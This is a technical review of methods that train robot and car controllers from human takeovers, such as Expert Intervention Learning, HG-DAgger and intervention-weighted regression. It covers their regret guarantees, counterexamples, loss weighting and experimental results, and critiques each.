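Other methods use the steps before a takeover without dividing them into good and bad. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) compares them in pairs. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse as the takeover approaches, so step 50 should score better than step 55. Peng and colleagues assign high values to the operator's actions and low values to the learner actions that the operator overrides. Reinforcement learning then passes these values on to the unlabelled steps, which takes the place of the window.

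*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of bad steps for a cruise control that adapts its speed to the driver. When a driver presses a pedal, the algorithm stretches the resulting speed profile backwards by half the length of the intervention, up to three seconds, and averages it with the original profile. The correction then begins before the point where the driver felt the need to intervene. In a simulator study with 43 participants, drivers were more satisfied with this system than with the standard one and intervened less often.

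### Why the actions have to come from a list

The copying loss compares the operator's action with every alternative, which takes 63 comparisons per step when there are 64 manoeuvres. A steering angle that can take any value has infinitely many alternatives, so the loss can no longer sum over them. Choosing an action is also harder, because the controller has to search for the lowest score instead of scoring all 64 manoeuvres and taking the lowest. As LeCun and colleagues explain, gradient methods can do this if the score is smooth, though the search may miss the true minimum.

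The human operator steered without choosing from a list of manoeuvres, so Spencer and colleagues matched each stretch of operator control to the manoeuvre whose predicted path was closest to the path the car took. They measured closeness by the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to end, without either turning back. The learner therefore copies the nearest available manoeuvre and loses any finer detail in the operator's steering.

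Another reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper worried about operators who pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next. The constraints then contradict each other, because left has to score strictly lower than right and right strictly lower than left. But the copying loss, which is a hinge loss, is still zero if left and right have the same score and straight has a higher one, and the learner then passes on either side. A margin between actions would make zero loss impossible here, but the learner would still pick one of the two sides.

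That advantage can disappear when the actions are continuous. Zhu and colleagues train a separate policy network that outputs steering and acceleration directly, so it doesn't need a list of actions to choose from. Its loss combines the squared cost of its action, given by a learned cost function, with the squared distance between its action and the operator's. If the operator steers equally often to −1 and to +1 in the same situation, the distance term is smallest at 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. The learner then avoids the crash only if the cost function already assigns a high cost to going straight.

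## What Expert Intervention Learning guarantees and how it performed

Each round of Expert Intervention Learning produces a learner that reaches new states, so a low loss on past drives does not ensure a low loss on the next one. Spencer and colleagues address this by treating training as a repeated game, reusing the argument behind DAgger.

### Regret and follow-the-leader

In round i of the game, the learner drives with parameters θ_i. The labelled steps from that drive define a loss function ℓ_i(θ), which measures how badly any choice of θ would score them. The learner incurs the loss ℓ_i(θ_i) and picks new parameters for the next round. The analysis allows the loss function to change arbitrarily between rounds, as if an adversary chose it, so it doesn't require a model of how changing θ alters the states that the car reaches.

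After N rounds, ε_N is the average loss of the best single θ, chosen with hindsight and kept fixed for all N drives:

ε_N = min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ).

The average regret, γ_N, is how much more than this the learner paid:

γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ_i) − ε_N.

Suppose a learner has losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 over four rounds, averaging 0.5, and the best fixed θ would have averaged 0.2 on the same four drives. Then ε_4 = 0.2 and γ_4 = 0.3. A training rule is "no-regret" if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the losses are. A no-regret learner can still have high losses, as long as no fixed θ would have done much better.

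Expert Intervention Learning and DAgger both use follow-the-leader, which picks the θ with the lowest total loss over all past rounds.

### Why at least one learner must do well

Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one of the learners θ_1, …, θ_N has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states that it visits itself. The proof takes three lines:

1. The smallest of the numbers ℓ_1(θ_1), …, ℓ_N(θ_N) is no larger than their average.
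2. Their average equals ε_N + γ_N, by the definition of γ_N.
3. So some learner θ_i has ℓ_i(θ_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N, and ℓ_i measures the loss on the states that θ_i itself visited.

In the four-round example the bound is 0.5, and the last three learners meet it.

As the regret approaches zero, the bound approaches ε_N. How small ε_N is depends on the features and the labels. If the features leave out something that the operator reacts to, no single θ fits all the drives and ε_N stays large. The theorem also doesn't identify which learner is the good one, so the engineer has to compare the candidates on validation data at the end.

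The proof treats ℓ_i as an average over every drive that learner i might make, but a real round includes only a few. Ross and colleagues extended their version of the theorem to cover a limited number of drives per round, and in their general result the number of rounds needed grows with T², where T is the number of steps in a drive. The longest drives in the car tests below had 70 steps, so T² is 4,900, while the tests on the real car ran for 24 rounds. Such bounds are usually far from tight, so 24 rounds may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

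### Stop signals, recoveries or both

The proof does not depend on which loss the learner minimises, so Spencer and colleagues apply it to each of the two parts of their loss and then to the sum.

When training uses only the bounds loss ℓ_B, which requires only an emergency stop button, some learner in the sequence has a bounds loss close to the best achievable. Spencer and colleagues call this learner "near-optimal", which is true for that loss but not necessarily for the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) that many policies can avoid takeovers without doing what the operator wanted.

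When training uses only the copying loss ℓ_C, as in HG-DAgger, the bound guarantees that some learner copies the operator's recoveries about as well as the policy class allows. But this loss doesn't measure the learner's own driving, so a learner can satisfy the bound and still need the operator to step in on every drive.

When both losses are used, the theorem bounds ℓ_B + λℓ_C by ε_N + γ_N. Neither loss can be negative, so ℓ_B is at most ε_N + γ_N and ℓ_C is at most (ε_N + γ_N)/λ. The guarantee about recoveries is therefore weak when λ is small.

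### A counterexample to HG-DAgger

Spencer and colleagues built a small decision problem to show that HG-DAgger can fail in this way. The learner starts in state s0 and can go left or right. If it goes right, the operator never has a reason to intervene. If it goes left, it reaches s1, which the operator does not consider good enough, so the operator takes over and goes left.

That leaves four possible policies. Spencer and colleagues count one penalty for each bad state and one for each recovery action that differs from the operator's.

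| Action at s0 | Action at s1 | Bounds penalty | Copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 0 |
| left | right | 2 | 1 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger uses only the last column, where three policies tie at zero. One of them goes left at both s0 and s1. It copies the recovery perfectly, so another takeover adds only data that it already fits. The policy therefore never changes, and the operator has to take over on every run.

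However, the counterexample leaves out the initial demonstrations, which Kelly and colleagues keep in the dataset in every round. An operator who dislikes s1 will go right at s0 in a demonstration. After even one such demonstration, a policy that goes left at s0 no longer matches all the data and so has nonzero loss, which means HG-DAgger goes right. Spencer and colleagues gave every method one full demonstration in their car tests, so the counterexample doesn't describe the HG-DAgger they tested either.

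A modified version does hold. Suppose the demonstrations never pass through s0, but a slippery patch sometimes puts the learner there. The operator tolerates s0 and takes over only at s1. HG-DAgger then never receives a label for s0, however many takeovers follow, so if the learner goes left there, it will keep doing so. Pronovost and colleagues repeat the general claim that HG-DAgger can learn to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them. That claim holds for states that the operator tolerates but never demonstrated, and it is much weaker for states along the demonstrated path.

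Expert Intervention Learning at least receives a signal in the modified version, because the takeover at s1 marks going left from s0 as bad. Spencer and colleagues write that their method will learn to go right in the original problem. With the hinge losses, whether it does depends on how it scores an action it has never tried. Suppose that at s0 left scores −1 and right scores 1, with the threshold B at 0. The learner picks left, the lower score, and the operator takes over at s1. Training raises the score for left to 0 and stops there, because the hinge loss is now zero. Right still scores 1, so the learner goes left again.

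The penalties in the table count how often the learner enters bad states, as the original objective does, whereas the bounds loss penalises only a failure to recognise them. A learner can therefore have zero bounds loss and still enter a bad state every time, if it scores all the alternatives as even worse. To avoid the bad state, it has to give the untried action a lower score. That lower score can come from a demonstration, from features that left and right share, or from initial scores below B for everything untried.

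### Zero loss without good driving

The flat score, which makes all three hinge losses zero, weakens the guarantee further. A learner whose weights are all zero has zero loss in every round, so ε_N and γ_N are both zero and the theorem gives its strongest bound. But all 64 of the car's manoeuvres tie at every step, so its driving depends on how the software breaks ties. If the software takes the first manoeuvre on the list and that is a hard left, the car steers into the wall while its loss stays at zero.

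For this learner, the theorem does not bound either the time spent outside the good-enough region or the disagreement with the operator during interventions, which are the two parts of the original objective. In the 100-step example record, a flat score satisfies the constraints for the 65 good-enough steps but violates the constraint for each of the 15 bad steps and all 63 comparisons at each of the 20 intervention steps. Its hinge loss is zero despite these 1,275 violations.

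Ross and colleagues avoid this problem in DAgger's guarantee for the task itself. They require the training loss to be at least as large as the 0–1 loss, which is 1 whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. A small training loss then means few disagreements, and the linear bound on task cost follows. The hinge losses of Expert Intervention Learning don't meet this requirement, but a margin would fix the copying loss. If it were

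max(0, 1 + Q_θ(s,a) − Q_θ(s,a′)),

it would be at least 1 whenever some other action a′ scored as low as the operator's action a. A similar margin around B would make every misclassified good or bad step cost at least 1. The car did learn to drive in the experiments, so training evidently found useful weights without a margin. The theorem just doesn't explain why it should.

### How fast the regret falls

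Spencer and colleagues state that follow-the-leader's average regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, citing *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012). This rate requires strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola. Hinge losses are made of straight pieces, so they aren't strongly convex.

Follow-the-leader can fail completely on straight-line losses. Suppose the learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 each round, and the loss is −x/2 in the first round and then alternates between x and −x. After the first round, x = 1 has the lowest total loss, so the learner picks 1 and loses 1. The total loss is now x/2, so the learner switches to −1 and loses 1 again when the next loss is −x. It keeps losing 1 per round, while always choosing x = 0 would give a total loss of 0. Fotakis, in slides also called *Online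 Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, lists such instability as one of two obvious concerns about the rule. A guarantee that holds for any sequence of losses has to cover this one, even though a car's data probably don't alternate so neatly.

Spencer and colleagues offer online gradient descent as an alternative, which needs only convex losses with bounded slopes and a bounded range of weights. Its average regret falls in proportion to 1/√N. Ignoring constants, reducing the regret to a hundredth takes about 10,000 rounds at this rate and about 100 at the faster rate.

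The usual way to make a loss strongly convex is to add a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Without a margin, this makes things worse, because setting all the weights to zero makes both the penalty and the hinge losses zero, so follow-the-leader picks the flat score every time. Getting the fast rate this way therefore also requires a margin.

The proof also restricts the kind of score. Spencer and colleagues assume that the score is convex in θ, but the loss for bad steps contains the score with a minus sign, so the loss is convex in general only if the score is linear in θ. The car's score was linear. The same update can train a neural network, but the regret guarantee no longer applies because the network's score is not linear in θ.

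### A car at one-tenth scale

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on MuSHR, a racing platform that uses a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner, a depth camera and a small onboard computer. The car followed a rough reference path around a rectangular track. The path could turn sharply or run through obstacles, so the learner had to learn when to leave it.

They trained the car separately on two parts of the track, a straight hallway and a sharp right-hand corner. The hallway looked easy because its states repeat. Cutting the tip of the corner hardly changes the features, but it causes a crash. All methods started from the same very bad weights and one full demonstration. In every round, the car started in roughly the same place and drove 50 to 70 steps (10 to 15 metres), and then each method retrained on all the data collected so far.

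In simulation, the program that played the operator scored manoeuvres with hand-tuned weights. Spencer and colleagues used these scores to measure how much worse the learner's choices were than the program's on a fixed set of test states. Expert Intervention Learning did best on both parts of the track, the hallway and the corner, whether they counted only the operator's steps or all steps. HG-DAgger needed about as many total steps as DAgger but fewer from the operator. The hallway was harder than the corner because much of its data was repetitive, so the learner took longer to find the states that mattered.

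These conditions suited the method. The program used the same five features and 64 manoeuvres as the learner, so some set of weights could match it exactly. It also took over exactly at its threshold, without delay. The fixed test set makes the methods easy to compare, but the theorem concerns the states each learner reaches by itself.

A human operator supervised the real car, with instructions to intervene as consistently as possible to prevent collisions and jerky steering. The corner was the harder part here because of errors in the car's estimate of its own position. The sample counts below are the number of steps the learner needed before it consistently got round the corner without a collision. Jerkiness is how fast the steering angle changes. The figures for jerkiness and distance to obstacles are for the final policies, after 24 rounds.

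| Driver | Operator steps | Total steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Behavioural cloning | no success in 1,680 | no success in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

On the real car, Expert Intervention Learning needed about a minute of human driving in total, while cloning failed even after 24 demonstrations. But HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer samples, the reverse of the result in simulation. Expert Intervention Learning took 39% more operator steps than HG-DAgger and twice as many total steps (16 rounds against 8, at 70 steps per round). Spencer and colleagues nevertheless describe the difference as slight and write that the real car confirmed their finding from simulation.

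Expert Intervention Learning's advantage on the real car was smoother driving. HG-DAgger's final policy weaved and was 61% jerkier, though it kept slightly further from obstacles. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's data, which consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. This is plausible, but the operator's instructions suggest another reason. The operator took over when the steering was jerky, so the timing of takeovers carried information about smoothness, and only Expert Intervention Learning used it.

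Both explanations are based on one corner and a single number per method, with no measure of spread, so a different operator or a repeat of the test could change the ranking. HG-DAgger also performed better in the 2026 highway test by Zhu and colleagues, in which people often took over late.

### Eager and passive operators

The simulated operator's threshold sets how much bad driving it tolerates. Spencer and colleagues varied this threshold in five steps from −1, for an operator that takes over very readily, to 1, for one that rarely does. They compared the learners after 200 steps of driving.

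Learners did best with an intermediate threshold for intervening. An operator with a low threshold corrected the learner before it could make many different mistakes, so the operator spent more steps in control and the learner saw less of what could go wrong. Lowering the threshold further eventually leaves the operator in control all the time, which is behavioural cloning. An operator with a very high threshold rarely took over, so the learner received few examples of recovery and hardly any bad labels.

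Part of the passive operator's poor result may come from how Spencer and colleagues measured error. They compared every learner with the program's best manoeuvre, whatever the threshold. But a higher threshold enlarges the good-enough region, which gives the learner an easier standard to meet. A learner could therefore satisfy a tolerant operator completely and still have a large error.

Spencer and colleagues advise operators to be patient when they can. In their simulation, the only drawback of patience was slower learning, whereas the operator of a real car also has to prevent crashes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives similar advice for robot arms. In very uncertain states, letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than frequent guidance. Under the paper's protocol, the operator leaves a badly off-course robot alone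 until the attempt times out, and demonstrates the whole task after five failures in a row. The benefit of holding back was observed during training sessions and not tested in a controlled comparison. The advice also concerns reinforcement learning, in which a robot can learn from the outcome of an unassisted attempt. Expert Intervention Learning has no reward to learn from, and it would count the early part of a badly off-course run as good because the operator had not intervened.

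### An inconsistent expert

The 2021 article adds a test with a less reliable teacher. Spencer and colleagues used CarRacing, a video game in which the controller sees the track from above. They fixed the car's acceleration at a low value and removed the brake, so the controller could only steer left, go straight or steer right. They also shrank each image to 8 × 8 pixels.

The expert was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Its action values determined both how it drove and when it took over. These values often differed widely between states that looked almost the same. As a result, the expert let some bad driving pass and interrupted some good driving, which produced wrong labels.

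Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned from fewer samples than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues conclude that an expert's inconsistency or poor driving limits how good the learner can become, and they expect novice human operators to have a similar effect.

The learner could have represented the expert exactly, because it received the eight outputs of the expert's hidden layer and had to learn only the 27 numbers of the final layer. Its features were therefore not the obstacle. Wrong good and bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because HG-DAgger doesn't use such labels and also stopped improving. The erratic takeovers may also have given both methods a poor selection of recoveries to copy. Spencer and colleagues add that the inconsistent scores left the training objective without a unique best solution, so the result depended heavily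 on the initial weights.

They didn't run the same game with a consistent expert, so the test cannot separate the effects of inconsistent takeovers from those of the expert's ordinary driving errors. Real operators are likely to have both problems. Schwager and colleagues cite Expert Intervention Learning when they warn that such methods work well only if people intervene consistently. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real corrections of robot arms are often suboptimal and can diverge from the learner's policy as training goes on.

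## Intervention-weighted regression

Expert Intervention Learning compares the operator's action with every alternative on a list, but a robot arm that moves continuously in six dimensions has no such list. Mandlekar and colleagues, who worked with such arms in 2020, proposed intervention-weighted regression, which is ordinary behavioural cloning on a different mix of data. The learner copies the operator's interventions, as in HG-DAgger, and also its own past steps, with each operator step usually weighted more heavily than each learner step.

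### Why the learner copies itself

Training a learner on what it already does helps it keep those skills during retraining. Suppose a learner grasps a coffee pod reliably but fails to insert it into the machine. The operator corrects only the insertions, so HG-DAgger adds only insertions to the data. The same network controls both movements, so fitting the new data can change how it approaches the pod. The retrained learner may now miss a grasp that used to work, and the operator has to spend the next round correcting that.

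Copying the learner's own steps keeps its behaviour roughly unchanged, which also keeps the interventions useful. Each intervention starts near a state where the previous learner got stuck, so it helps a retrained learner only if that learner still gets close to that state.

### The bottleneck assumption

Mandlekar and colleagues call a part of a task a bottleneck if only a precise sequence of actions gets through it. To insert a coffee pod, for example, the arm must line it up with the slot and push it along a narrow path, or the pod hits the rim. A car, by contrast, can stay on the road with many different steering angles.

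Intervention-weighted regression is based on the assumption that a policy cloned from demonstrations makes most of its errors near bottlenecks. The operator takes over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hands back control once the robot is through. If this is right, the time of a takeover shows where a bottleneck is, and the intervention shows how to get past it. The operator's steps should then get extra weight because they cover the parts of the task where small errors cause failure.

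Some takeovers have other causes. An operator may step in because the arm has stopped in mid-air, and the extra weight then goes to moving it through open space. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people take over when progress stalls, which is compatible with the assumption but doesn't confirm it, since an arm can stall at the rim of the slot or far from it.

### A lower bound on the return

Mandlekar and colleagues derive weighted cloning from reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy with a high expected return. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning all the states and actions of one attempt. R(τ) is its return, and p_θ(τ) is the probability that the learner produces it. The quantity to maximise is the logarithm of the learner's average return,

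log E_{p_θ}[R(τ)],

where E with a subscript means the average over trajectories drawn from that distribution.

Now take any other distribution over trajectories, q. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) turns the average over the learner's trajectories into an average over q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound:

J(θ, q) = E_q[log R(τ) + log p_θ(τ) − log q(τ)] ≤ log E_{p_θ}[R(τ)].

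The last two terms of J are together the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from the learner's behaviour. So

J(θ, q) = E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_θ).

The divergence is zero if q matches the learner exactly, and it grows as q includes more trajectories that the learner would rarely produce.

An example shows how the two terms oppose each other. Suppose every trajectory is either good, with a return of 1, or poor, with a return of 0.1, and the learner produces each kind half the time. Its average return is 0.55, whose natural logarithm is −0.60.

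| Good trajectories in q | Average log return | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 80% | −0.46 | 0.19 | −0.65 |
| 91% | −0.21 | 0.39 | −0.60 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

J is highest when 91% of the trajectories in q are good, at which point it equals the log of the learner's average return. Removing every poor trajectory lowers J because q then differs too much from what the learner does.

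Mandlekar and colleagues treat q as the dataset and raise J by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. With the learner fixed, the operator improves q by intervening.
2. With q fixed, training changes θ to raise J.

In step 2, only the term log p_θ(τ) depends on θ. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, the learner's actions and the machine's reactions to them, and θ affects only the action probabilities. Step 2 therefore looks for the θ that maximises the average of log π_θ(a|s) over the state-action pairs in q, which is behavioural cloning on q. If the policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to the network's output, this is the same as minimising the squared error.

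### What the derivation assumes about the operator

The bound and the cloning step follow from the mathematics, but step 1 is an assumption about people. For a fixed learner, the best q is proportional to R(τ)p_θ(τ), which gives the 91% in the example. Operators don't compute this distribution, but Mandlekar and colleagues assume that operators move the data towards it because they intervene where the robot would otherwise fail. Mandlekar and colleagues add that q stays close to the learner's behaviour because the learner produced every step outside the interventions.

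Interventions are harder to reconcile with the KL term because they contain actions that the learner would seldom take. Otherwise, the operator would not have needed to step in. If the learner always takes the same action in a given state, a single different action there makes the divergence infinite. With a noisy learner, the divergence stays finite, but an intervention can still add more to the divergence than to the log return.

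Expectation-maximisation guarantees that the average return never falls, but only if step 1 finds the best q for the current learner. The guarantee doesn't hold if the operator improves q without finding the best one. The derivation is therefore a good reason to clone a weighted dataset, but it doesn't prove that the next learner will be better.

It also leaves the composition of q open. HG-DAgger corresponds to the assumption that q contains only the operator's steps. Mandlekar and colleagues assume instead that q mixes the intervention set D_I with the learner's own steps, D_R:

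q(s, a) ∝ wρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a).

Here ρ_I and ρ_R describe how often each state-action pair occurs in the two sets, and w is the intervention weight, which the original paper writes as α. Nothing in the bound determines w. Mandlekar and colleagues chose

w = |D_R| / |D_I|,

the number of learner steps divided by the number of operator steps, because it worked well across their datasets without tuning.

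### What the weight does

The weight applies to each step, so with w = 4, one operator step counts as much as four learner steps. The formula gives both sets equal influence only if ρ_I and ρ_R are counts. If each summed to one, w = 1 would split the influence evenly, and w = 4 would give the operator 80% of it.

Equal influence also allows a simple implementation. The computer draws half of every training batch from D_I and half from D_R, and minimises

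average over D_I of ‖π_θ(s) − a‖² + average over D_R of ‖π_θ(s) − a‖².

The 100-step example record contains 80 learner steps and 20 operator steps, so w = 80/20 = 4.

| Steps | What happens | Share in plain cloning | Share with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45, 81–100 | ordinary driving by the learner | 65% | 41% |
| 46–60 | drift towards the edge | 15% | 9% |
| 61–80 | recovery by the operator | 20% | 50% |

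The 15 drifting steps still carry about 9% of the weight in the loss, and the learner copies them, so a network that fits this record perfectly will drift for 15 steps and then recover. Expert Intervention Learning treats the same steps as bad, but squared-error regression on recorded actions cannot mark an action as one to avoid. Later methods remove these steps.

According to *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), intervention-weighted regression puts the initial demonstrations in the same class as the learner's steps, which lowers the demonstrations' influence. If there are 9,000 demonstration steps, 24,000 learner steps and 9,000 intervention steps, the demonstrations make up 21% of the data but receive only 14% of the weight.

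### Averaging two drivers

A regression at a single state shows what the learner does when its own record and the operator's disagree. Suppose the data contain 100 samples from one state. In 90 of them the learner steered 0 degrees, and in the other 10 the operator steered 10 degrees. The learner has to choose one angle x, and training minimises

90x² + 10w(x − 10)².

The solution is the weighted average, x = 100w / (90 + 10w).

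| Method | w | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning of all steps | 1 | 1° |
| Equal batches | 9 | 5° |
| Operator's steps alone | no limit | 10° |

With equal batches, the learner steers 5 degrees, which neither driver ever did. Whether this is an improvement depends on why they disagreed. If 0 degrees was the mistake that led to the takeovers, the learner has made half of the correction and may still hit the obstacle. If 0 degrees was fine and the operator merely preferred a wider turn, the change was unnecessary. The regression produces 5 degrees in both cases. The average can also be worse than either action. In an example from Teegavarapu and colleagues, the learner grasps an object from the left and the operator's corrections grasp it from the right, so the retrained learner may miss it altogether.

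A learner that outputs a probability distribution can avoid the average of 5 degrees by steering 0 degrees half the time and 10 degrees the other half. But if 10 degrees is correct, this learner is off by 10 degrees half the time, while the averaging learner is always off by 5.

The conflict matters less when the two drivers were in different states. In the example record, the learner drifts in the middle of the lane and the operator recovers near the lane's edge, so the network can largely fit both behaviors.

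### When takeovers become rare

As the learner improves, the operator takes over less often and w rises. If the operator controls 20% of the steps, w is 4; at 5% it is 19, and at 1% it is 99. If an early learner is so poor that the operator controls more than half of the steps, w falls below 1 and each operator step counts for less than a learner step.

As the learner's own samples accumulate, the rising weight keeps them from outweighing the corrections. Suppose that after the first round in the steering example, the learner visits the same state 90 more times per round and the operator doesn't take over there again. All the new samples record the current learner's steering angle.

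| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning of all steps | 1° | 1° | 1° |
| Equal batches | 5° | 6.25° | 6.9° |

Plain cloning stays at 1 degree because adding samples at the average doesn't change the average. With equal batches, the operator's ten samples keep half the weight (w is 27 by round 3), so the learner keeps moving towards 10 degrees without further help.

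Peng and colleagues encountered the swamping problem in their own reinforcement learning method. Their car sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of a drive, although the operator had shown it how several times, because each demonstration was so short that it made up very little of the data. They also draw equal batches from the operator's and the learner's steps. In CARLA, training without equal batches lowered success from 73% to 33%, as much as removing the learner's unassisted steps did. Part of that drop may be due to less teaching, since the operator supplied only 2,800 steps in the run without equal batches, compared with 6,600 in the balanced run.

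With a weight as large as w = 99, a few clumsy corrections can influence the learner as much as thousands of its ordinary steps. When Liu and colleagues varied the share of interventions in the training data on two simulated assembly tasks, success was highest at 50% and fell on either side. They suggest that a smaller share wastes the interventions and a larger one leaves too little variety in the data. They used only first-round data, so they didn't test whether 50% is also best for a learner that rarely needs help. Their method also ignored the steps just before each takeover, which Mandlekar and colleagues kept.

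### The experiments with a simulated arm

Mandlekar and colleagues tested the method in simulation because the pandemic kept them away from their robots. The operator watched a video stream of the arm in a web browser. The operator took control by holding down a button on a smartphone, and the arm then followed the phone's movements.

In the threading task, which had two bottlenecks, the arm picked up a wooden rod and inserted it into a ring that moved if the rod touched it. In the coffee machine task, which had three, the arm picked up a pod, inserted it and closed the lid. The learner received the exact positions of the objects, so it didn't have to find them in camera images.

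Every operator began with 30 demonstrations, which trained the base policy. Three rounds of interventions followed, and each round lasted until the operator had supplied about a third as many steps as the demonstrations contained. By the end, the interventions had doubled the amount of data from the operator. In a control condition called "full demos", the operator doubled it with further demonstrations instead. Another variant copied all the steps without extra weight. These are the final success rates:

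| Method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 58.0% ± 9.2 | 52.0% ± 3.5 |
| Full demos | 76.7% ± 2.3 | 64.9% ± 8.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% ± 8.1 | 69.6% ± 10.1 |
| All steps, unweighted | 74.7% ± 1.2 | not tested |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% ± 5.0 | 87.5% ± 9.4 |

On the threading task, HG-DAgger and the unweighted variant did no better than training on full demonstrations. Interventions were more useful than full demonstrations on this task only when training both kept the learner's steps and gave extra weight to the operator's steps.

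Results from the intermediate rounds suggest what each part contributes. After the first round of threading, HG-DAgger was at 57.3%, no better than the base policy, while the unweighted variant reached 76.0%. This fits the argument that discarding the learner's steps disturbs behaviour that worked. The unweighted variant then stopped improving, as plain cloning does in the steering example, and HG-DAgger caught up. Intervention-weighted regression reached 84.0% in the first round and 90.7% in the second, then ended at 87.3%.

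### Training on each other's data

Each learner collected its own data, so a better learner may also have collected better data. To separate the two effects, Mandlekar and colleagues trained every method on every final threading dataset.

| Training method | Data from HG-DAgger | Data from the unweighted variant | Data from intervention-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
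| All steps, unweighted | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

Intervention-weighted regression did as well on HG-DAgger's data as on its own, so its advantage must come mainly from the training rule. Results were similar on the coffee machine task, where intervention-weighted regression reached 85.6% on HG-DAgger's data, while HG-DAgger reached only 71.6% on the data from intervention-weighted regression. These are the paper's most convincing results because both methods learned from identical recordings, so differences in the operator's skill or practice cannot explain the gap.

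The data did make some difference in threading. On the recordings from intervention-weighted regression, the unweighted variant came within 1.3 points of the weighted one. Better learners produced those recordings, so they probably contained fewer bad steps for the extra weight to correct.

Mandlekar and colleagues also tested whether retraining between rounds was necessary. One operator supplied all the interventions in a single round, correcting only the base policy. This made no significant difference on the threading task, but success on the coffee machine task was about 7 points lower. They suggest that a longer task with more bottlenecks gives a learner more ways to fail, and that one base policy doesn't reveal all of them. The 7-point difference is weak evidence for this, because the coffee results had spreads of up to 10 points.

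### How far to trust the numbers

One operator supplied all the threading data, and three supplied the coffee machine data. Each result averages three training runs with different random seeds. The 12-point lead over HG-DAgger on threading is larger than the spread of either method, but it might have been different with another operator.

The reported scores are also too high. Mandlekar and colleagues saved many versions of each policy during training, tested each in 50 attempts and reported the best result. If ten versions all had a true success rate of 80%, the best would usually score about 88% by chance. Reporting the best result raises every method's score, so it affects the ranking less than the percentages, but it helps methods most when their performance fluctuates during training.

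### Later tests on roads and robots

Intervention-weighted regression also did well in driving, where few bottlenecks are as narrow as the slot for a coffee pod. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had people supervise learners in the MetaDrive simulator. Intervention-weighted regression reached the destination in 64% of test drives, against 4% for HG-DAgger, which they credit to the extra weight on interventions. It had more collisions per drive, 3.39 against 2.38, but its car got much further. Each method had only one run and one person. The paper groups intervention-weighted regression with methods that do not use the learner's unassisted driving, so the version tested may have differed from the original.

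Peng and colleagues found the same ranking in MetaDrive and CARLA. In their user study, people who trained the learners rated intervention-weighted regression's performance 3.7 out of 5 and HG-DAgger's 2.2.

The method needs a reasonable learner to start with, because half of the training weight goes to copying it. *MILE* tested the method with a weak initial policy, a simulated operator and no demonstrations. After 15 episodes or a similar number of interventions, intervention-weighted regression matched the paper's own method in a simple spacecraft-landing game but fell behind it on all three robot-arm tasks. On one of those tasks, adding expert demonstrations made the imitation-based methods competitive, though they levelled off at about the expert's success rate.

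The most direct challenge comes from Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*. They used diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and each policy predicted 16 actions at a time. Some of these 16-step segments contained both operator and learner actions. One version of the training copied only the operator's part of such a segment, and the version modelled on intervention-weighted regression copied the learner's actions as well. Both used the same underlying method and a simulated teacher whose actions were optimal. These are the success rates when each version collected its own data:

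| Task | Operator's actions only | With the learner's actions |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block) | 71.0% | 41.2% |
| PickCan | 98.6% | 84.0% |
| Square | 92.1% | 69.5% |
| TwoArmLift | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| ThreePiece (assembly) | 96.3% | 65.4% |

Copying the learner's actions also lowered success on all five tasks when both versions trained on the same fixed dataset. It performed worst of six methods on a real-robot task of picking two tomatoes and putting them in a bowl. It failed in all ten trials in which the upper tomato hung at the back of the plant.

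Li and colleagues suggest that the learner's actions can be poor even when nobody intervenes, and that copying them preserves the faults. Mandlekar and colleagues found the opposite, and the quality of the recorded learners may explain part of the difference. In the 2020 experiments, the first recorded learner already succeeded more than half the time. In the 2026 simulations where each version collected its own data, the early data came from learners that had started from scratch, so much of what the later learner copied was bad. A diffusion policy can also reproduce two conflicting actions separately instead of averaging them, so it can still make the full mistake.

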